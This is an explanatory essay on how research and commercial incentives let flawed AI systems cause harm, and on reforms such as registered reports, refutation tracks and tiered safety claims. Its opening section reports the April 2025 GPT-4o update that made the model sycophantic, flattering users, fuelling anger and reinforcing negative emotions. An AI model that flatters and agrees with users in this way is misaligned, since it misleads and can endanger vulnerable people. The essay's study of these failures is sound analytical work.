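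The update was available to everyone by Friday 25 April. It made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said it also fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, though not all of them would have used the updated model in the few days it was live. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and restored an earlier version over the next day or so.

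OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Its A/B test could not make up for this, because OpenAI judged the results by the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings it had partly trained the model on. If users reward flattery, training on their ratings makes the model more flattering, and the more flattering model then scores better in the A/B test.

People do reward flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI model. They were randomly assigned either a flattering model or one that was readier to disagree. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the flattering model were about one point more convinced that they were right, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers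 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A second experiment, in which 804 people read about invented conflicts, found larger effects on their judgement.

Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions immediately after one conversation, not what they later did. They used a model built for the experiment, although it agreed with users about as often as commercial models do. Their results show that flattery can affect judgement and that users prefer it, but not that the April update injured anyone.

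Evidence of more serious harm comes from journalists and lawsuits. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) that the New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases are a strong reason to investigate, but without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway. The cases also aren't limited to the days when the update was live.

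The claims in the lawsuits are unproven, and several concern more than one version of the model. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in August 2025. He died two weeks before the April update, so that update cannot have caused his death, whatever a court decides about earlier versions. A mother later sued over her daughter's suicide, which she attributes to the chatbot's design, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. On 14 October 2026, eight US states filed separate suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety and cite sycophancy as evidence that it manipulated users to keep them engaged.

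Even with better measures, rare crises would be hard to detect in a small A/B test. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A trial with 10,000 users would include about seven such people, too few to show whether a new version had made things worse.

### Whether false belief causes the harm

Organisations kept using Epic's first model after University of Michigan researchers published its poor results in 2021. This is rough evidence that false belief is not the main cause of harm, because people misled by a false belief should stop using a bad system once they learn the truth. More than 100 organisations still used the model in August 2025. All four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied in 2026 had relied on it for live alerts until they installed the second version. One of the four was the University of Michigan,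 whose data on the second version begins only in November 2024.

Those hospitals may have had sensible reasons. The first version worked much better in some places than in others, medical guidelines strongly recommend screening for sepsis, and federal agencies judge hospitals on how they handle it. A hospital could know the model's limits and still prefer it to no alert. Turning the model off had also become difficult. Wong and colleagues would have liked to test both versions side by side without showing clinicians the alerts, but the hospitals depended on those alerts for patient care.

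Commercial pressure can also keep a flawed system in use after its makers know about the flaw, even if none of them believe it is fixed. The version that OpenAI restored in April 2025 dated from March, and it was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had complained publicly about "the last couple of" updates. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and programming. In October, after OpenAI had moved to a safer model that some users found cold, the head of ChatGPT told employees they faced their greatest competitive pressure yet. An attached memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Part of this account comes from anonymous employees, and OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement".

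Some systems are used on people without anyone relying on a research claim. In 2020, Replika used OpenAI's technology for an app in which people created chatbot friends. OpenAI had not trained the model to give therapy, but many users fell in love with their chatbots or said they needed them to manage depression and suicidal thoughts. Some were distraught when Replika began charging for erotic messages. Gretchen Krueger, who then worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the technology and found that it sometimes gave disturbing advice about eating disorders and suicide. She told the New York Times that some of the harm to users had been foreseen.

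Buyers may also have false beliefs about a system because the seller knowingly misled them, not because someone made an honest mistake in an experiment. Thais cites Amazon, which misrepresented how police could use its face recognition software when marketing it, and Baidu, which cheated on the ImageNet benchmark.

False belief did matter in some of these cases. Hospitals that installed Epic's first model without checking it had little evidence beyond the company's figures. OpenAI wrongly took users' approval as a sign that its update was better. After loud complaints corrected that belief, it withdrew the update within days. The outcome may have differed from that of Epic's model because OpenAI could switch versions almost overnight, already had a replacement, and had vocal customers demanding one.

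None of the four cases documents the whole path from a published research claim to an injured person. Epic's figures came from its own information sheet, and OpenAI's tests were internal. The Covid-19 and face studies were published research, but no one has traced an injury to them. So publishing incentives can explain why bad results circulate even if they don't explain most of the harm from systems in use.

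### The cost of waiting

Caution can also lead to deaths. Dutta and colleagues cite research in which each hour of delay in treating sepsis was associated with a 4% increase in deaths. If a hospital spends years testing a sepsis alert that works, some patients the alert could have saved may die in the meantime.

Breast cancer screening in Sweden gives a measure of what is at stake. In the MASAI trial, chance determined how radiologists would read the mammograms of about 106,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the other, an AI system first estimated the risk, and usually only the high-risk mammograms got a second reader. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial*, reported these results:

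| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Total readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Some cancers would never have caused trouble, so finding more of them isn't always a benefit. A better measure is the number of interval cancers, which are found between screenings, often because the last screening missed them. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Lancet* that there were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show only that AI-supported screening was no worse, and it did.

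The trial enrolled its first women in 2021, so the final results took almost five years. If a country that screens a million women a year would have had the same results, it missed about 1,400 earlier diagnoses for each year it waited. Many of those cancers would have been found later and others would have been harmless, so this figure is not a count of lives lost.

But nobody could have been sure in 2021 that the system would work. In 1998, American regulators approved an older kind of software for reading mammograms, and most clinics adopted it before there was good evidence from routine practice. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared more than 600,000 mammograms and found that the software had not made radiologists more accurate.

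Hospitals can avoid much of the delay by combining the trial with the launch. A large network can rarely install a tool everywhere at once, so it can randomly choose which hospitals get it first and compare them with those still waiting. The network has to choose its measure of success in advance and be willing to remove the tool from the first hospitals if it fails. Removing it is much easier before they have come to depend on it.

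## Changing what research is rewarded for

Researchers can preregister a study by publishing a dated plan that states the hypothesis, the data and the analysis before they see any results. Readers can then check whether the paper followed the plan or switched to a more flattering measure of success.

Preregistration doesn't oblige anyone to publish a disappointing result. In a related format, the registered report, reviewers assess the plan before the experiment, and if they approve it, the journal commits to publishing the findings whatever they turn out to be. Reviewers later check only whether the researchers followed the plan and interpreted the results responsibly. The Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that registered reports are associated with greater research rigor* counts 295 journals that had adopted the format since 2013, most of them in neuroscience and the social sciences.

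### Accepting papers before the results are known

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

Part of this gap may arise because psychologists choose registered reports when they doubt a hypothesis, for instance to retest a famous finding, and save the hypotheses they believe in for ordinary papers. But this can't easily explain the 96%. If studies have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect, they should support at most 80% of their hypotheses, even if every hypothesis is true. Reaching 96% without selective reporting would require almost every hypothesis to be true and almost every test to detect a true effect, and tests in psychology are generally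 not that sensitive. So this choice of format may help explain why the figure for registered reports is as low as 44%, but publication bias and flexible analysis probably account for much of the 96%.

*Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (O'Mahony, 2023) matched each of 170 registered reports with two ordinary papers and also found that the registered reports supported fewer hypotheses. Citation rates differed little, so authors don't seem to lose influence by using the format. Authors chose the format themselves, and matching can't remove the effect of that choice. O'Mahony cautions that the comparison doesn't establish a cause.

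The evidence for preregistration without a promise of publication is mixed. In medicine, Kaplan and Irvin found that 17 of 30 trials (57%) showed a benefit before registration became compulsory in 2000, compared with 2 of 25 (8%) afterwards, though other changes may have contributed. But a comparison of 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar ones found no clear difference in the share of positive results, although the preregistered studies had larger samples. Many plans are too vague to limit researchers' choices, and few readers compare a paper with its plan.

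### What would suit machine learning

Much machine learning research is exploratory. A team tries an idea, sees where it fails and changes it, sometimes several times a day. A plan that fixed the method at the start would rule out this useful work, and waiting for reviewers to approve each plan would add months, during which a competitor may publish first.

Registered reports suit the last stage better. A team could explore freely on its development data, then freeze the method and submit a plan for the final comparison. The plan would name the baselines, the number of tuning trials for each method, the random seeds and the smallest difference that would count as an improvement. The format also suits replications, comparisons of existing methods and tests of safety claims, because the researchers already know what they want to find out.

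A dated plan is weaker evidence in machine learning than in medicine, because a researcher can run a small experiment in an afternoon and write the plan after seeing a good result. Nobody can secretly run a five-year medical trial before registering it. Many test sets are also public, so a team may already know how its method does on them. For registration to be meaningful, someone else would have to hold the test data until the team had submitted its plan, much as Kaggle hides the answers that decide its competitions.

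For the exploratory stage, researchers could keep an open lab notebook, a running record of every experiment that others can read. This takes little work because software can record each training run automatically. A researcher could still report the best of 20 runs, but readers would see that there were 20. The main objection is that competitors could see a team's ideas. The team could avoid this by releasing the record only when the paper appears.

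### Checklists and code

NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019, and ICML, ICLR and the language conference ACL later adopted it, according to Vishwarupe and colleagues. Authors state whether they have supplied items such as code, data and training settings. The checklist reminds them what to include and helps reviewers spot omissions easily, and it takes both authors and reviewers little effort.

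The checklist's weakness is that authors fill it in themselves and reviewers rarely have time to check it. AuditOwl found some code for most of the NeurIPS 2025 papers it examined, but few had code for every result. Without a similar audit from before 2019, nobody can tell how much the checklist has improved code sharing.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) awards separate badges for making a paper's materials available, having them reviewed, and having the results validated. Authors can earn the review badge by showing confidential materials to reviewers without releasing them. Unlike a ticked box, the review and validation badges reflect another person's work, so they are more useful to readers but take more work to award. AI agents that rerun papers could reduce that work.

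### Judging support instead of novelty

The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) asks reviewers whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some of its readers would be interested, not whether the method is new or beats the best score. This gives researchers a better chance of publishing modest but well-supported results, and a reason to claim less when an exciting result is doubtful. The journal accepts papers all year and gives a special certification to reproducibility studies.

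A TMLR paper helps a career only if employers value it, and many researchers prefer the large conferences because more people see their work there. The conferences have narrowed this gap in visibility by letting some journal authors present too. NeurIPS (2026) selected only 88 journal papers for its December meeting, 64 of them from TMLR, though it receives tens of thousands of submissions.

Reviewers may also fail to follow written criteria. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) describes a researcher who chose TMLR because it invites reproducibility studies and still had to push back forcefully against indifferent reviewers. This is a single anecdote, and a better test would be to run the same audit on TMLR papers and conference papers to see which contain more unsupported claims.

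### Limits on volume

Some institutions have tried to restrict how many papers people submit. On 1 October 2026, arXiv, the website where many researchers post papers without waiting for peer review, limited each submitter to two a month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), it called the cap a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

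Submissions then rose to 42,152 in October, as Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That increase of about 4% is above the roughly 3% a month needed to double in two years, so the first month gives no sign that the cap slowed the growth, though one month is very little evidence. The cap limits each person's submissions, not the total, and most people presumably never posted more than two papers a month anyway. It can also delay a productive team whose papers are all sound.

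STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for 2027. Its programme committee wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may submit at most five papers. All submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may use AI.

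The previous two conferences had each received about 800 submissions. In November 2026, the public list for 2027 showed 1,665, so the rules didn't keep the total down. They may still have improved the papers, because people are more careful when a bad submission is public and carries their name. But reviewers who see the names may favour well-known authors. Authors can also explain a flawed experiment well on video, since a good explanation shows only that they understand the argument.

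### A place for refutations

All of these measures act before publication, and some wrong papers will get past them. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the largest machine learning conferences have almost no way to correct the record afterward. They can't make authors withdraw a paper, and they don't attach corrections to it. Critics can post comments or write on social media, but few later readers will find them. One researcher found that the makers of a new training method had tuned their baseline badly, but he described the problem only on Twitter because he thought the field wouldn't value a paper about it.

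They propose a conference track for refutations and critiques with the same prestige as ordinary papers. Reviewers would ask whether a critique is correct, concerns a central claim, helps future research and addresses influential work. The criticised authors could respond during the review, and the conference would link an accepted critique to the original paper. David Donoho, a co-author of the proposal, had argued that machine learning is unusually good at rerunning experiments. This is compatible with the proposal, because a result can be easy to check even if nobody gets credit for checking it.

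As an example of such a critique, three of the same researchers examined min-p, a method for choosing the next word from a language model's probabilities. The paper that introduced min-p claimed that the method produced better and more varied writing than established methods. The paper had the 18th highest review scores at ICLR 2025, and the conference selected it for a talk.

*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) found that the original min-p paper had left out a third of the scores that human raters gave, all of them for one of the two rival methods. The reanalysis then set aside the half of the test conditions meant to give less varied text, which the original paper had called "quite experimental". In the other half, it compared min-p with both rivals on quality and diversity at three randomness settings, making 12 comparisons. Min-p did significantly better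 in five at the usual 5% level. Running 12 tests makes it more likely that some will appear significant by chance, so the reanalysis also applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Only one comparison passed the stricter limit of about 0.4%.

This undermines the original claim that min-p was "consistently" better, but it doesn't show that min-p has no advantage. Its average score was higher than its rival's in all 12 comparisons, sometimes only slightly, and a test that can't confirm a small advantage can't rule one out either. (The same 53 people supplied the scores throughout, so the 12 comparisons are not independent evidence.)

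The critics' benchmark tests are more persuasive. When they tried the same number of settings for every method on the maths benchmark GSM8K, min-p did about as well as the others. The original authors pointed out that the critics had used the wrong prompt format for some models. With the standard format, min-p did better on two of 12 models. The tests took about 6,000 hours of computing on a high-end graphics processor, or 250 days on a single one.

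The original team added the missing scores to a table, ran a new study with human raters and withdrew a claim about how many software projects used min-p. According to the critics, the team didn't change its conclusions to match. A formal track would have given both sides independent reviewers to settle the remaining points.

One objection to the proposal is that the main conferences already accept important critiques, and have given one an award. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that critiques are harder to publish, because many reviewers don't care about the criticised work and a few have ties to it. They admit that much of their evidence is anecdotal. Another worry is that the track would encourage petty or hostile papers. The review criteria and the right of reply are meant to discourage them.

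Refutations can also be wrong. One team reported that a defence against manipulated images wasn't robust, then found errors in its own experiments and revised its claims. A track that publishes only refutations could create a new publication bias, since a team that repeated a famous experiment and confirmed the result would have nothing to submit. Reviewers can avoid this bias by accepting the plan for a check before anyone knows the result, as they do for registered reports.

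NeurIPS has adopted something close to the proposal, but narrower. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began at ICLR in 2018, is an official NeurIPS track for the first time in 2026, according to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*. The challenge's own *MLRC 2026* (2026) lists 16 accepted papers and a day of talks and posters on 10 December in Sydney. The track covers whether published results can be reproduced and whether they hold more generally. NeurIPS's *2026 Conference* page has a call for papers on reproducibility but none for refutations. Schaeffer and colleagues wanted the wider scope because a result can be reproducible and still not support the conclusion, as happened with BERT's score on the argument test.

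### Matching safety claims to the evidence outsiders can see

Safety claims need different rules because some of the evidence is dangerous to publish. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that NeurIPS sort each claim about an advanced model's safety into one of three tiers, and allow only weaker conclusions when outsiders can see less of the evidence. The examples below come from a paper they invented as an illustration.

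| Tier | Who can examine the evidence | Example | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Training raised refusals on a public test from 71% to 94% | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors | The model stayed below a danger threshold on 2,400 private questions about weapons | Strong but qualified conclusions |
| Restricted | No outsider | Ninety days of use brought no sign of worsening incidents | Background only, never a reason to release the model |

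Authors would list every safety claim in their paper and state which version of the model they tested, under what conditions and with which safeguards on. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that most authors would need only minutes to confirm that their paper makes no such claim, and that the others might need several hours. In the second year, a panel of five to seven people would start examining confidential evidence for at most five papers. Authors who refused to justify their secrecy would first have to revise the paper, and in the worst cases NeurIPS would reject it without review.

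Authors could get around the rules by choosing more secrecy than they need, or by reporting a dangerous-capability test without drawing a conclusion from it. Vishwarupe and colleagues would therefore let reviewers challenge the choice of tier and apply the rules to any paper that reports such a test, whatever its authors conclude. Finding reviewers may be harder, because few people are qualified and many of them have worked with the companies concerned. The proposal excludes anyone who has collaborated with the authors in the past five years, which protects the panel's independence but shrinks the pool further.

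Companies also publish system cards and risk reports themselves, so a NeurIPS rule would not have applied to Anthropic's August report. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that companies still want the legitimacy of peer review, and that readers would learn something about a claim from a company's refusal to show its evidence even in confidence. This may work for research papers, but a similar rule for the documents that justify a release would have to come from a regulator or a large customer.

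### A code for safety research

Navaie proposes a broader code that laboratories, funders and conferences could all adopt. It has eight principles:

1. Publish plans, code and data, or document the reasons for withholding them.
2. Report failures as well as successes, along with funding and conflicts of interest.
3. Claim no more than the evidence supports.
4. Have a separate team try to reproduce or break the result.
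5. Keep the materials available in fixed, clearly labelled versions.
6. Attack the system methodically and report how.
7. Keep a record of what remains uncertain and what could prove the claim wrong.
8. State which decisions the result can and can't support.

The obligations grow with the stakes. A speculative paper would mainly have to label its conjectures, while a company using research to justify a release would have to meet all eight principles.

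To test whether people could apply the code, Navaie scored eight well-known papers on each principle, from 0 for absent to 2 for fully met. A second person scored three of the papers and agreed on 83% of the 24 scores. All eight papers got zero for full reporting and for keeping a record of uncertainty. Navaie writes that independent verification was also near zero in every group of papers, but the published averages for it range from 0 to 1. The exercise shows that two people can apply the scale similarly, but not that following the code makes research more reliable. Navaie describes the code as a proposal, not a validated intervention.

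The code would require a named committee to sign each decision to withhold evidence, give its reasons and set a date to reconsider. A public log would record that the decision exists without revealing the evidence. These rules would make it harder to justify secrecy with vague claims of danger.

Any code with many requirements invites people to satisfy the wording and ignore the purpose. Navaie's main defence is to choose some claims by lottery for independent checking. Suppose an unsupported claim is worth g to its author if nobody exposes it and costs L if someone does, and a share s of claims is checked. Overclaiming pays on average if

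(1 − s)g > sL.

If reviewers check 5% of claims, the penalty for being caught making a false claim must be at least 19 times the gain from an undetected one to deter it. A conference that can't make authors withdraw a paper can hardly impose a penalty that large. Even severe penalties may not be enough, since they failed to stop careless laboratories from displacing careful ones in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation.

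Navaie also recognises that a company that adopted the code alone would move more slowly than its competitors. Conferences could avoid this by requiring every paper they accept to follow the code. Funders could instead set aside 5% to 10% of their safety budgets for teams that want to try to refute prominent claims.

### Who gains from being careful

One test of whether a reform changes rewards is what it does for a careful researcher whose idea failed. A registered report gives that researcher a publication. A refutations track or a fund for independent checks would give other people a reason to test the claims of that researcher's less careful rivals. A checklist or a disclosure form does neither by itself. Dougherty and Kiesler (2026) make a similar point about rules for disclosing the use of AI in *A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem*. They argue that records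 of how researchers produced a result achieve little unless people gain something from being accountable. They would start with peer reviews, which they want journals to publish, credit and hold to the same standards as other scholarship.

Paperwork can still be a necessary first step. Nobody can audit a random sample of papers if the authors kept no records. The restricted tier in Vishwarupe and colleagues' scheme has a practical effect because it limits what authors may conclude.

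Employers have more influence over careers than any conference does. In *How Will We Judge?* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes a proposal from a group of theory faculty that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, alongside any earlier ones, and test how well the candidate understands them. A fourth recent paper would then add nothing to an application, which would weaken the incentive that drives Smaldino and McElreath's simulation.

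If committees judged candidates on only three papers each, researchers would still have some incentive to publish more, because a candidate with 30 papers could submit the three that turned out best, partly by luck. But a committee reading three papers per candidate instead of 30 would have time to check whether anyone else had obtained the same results.
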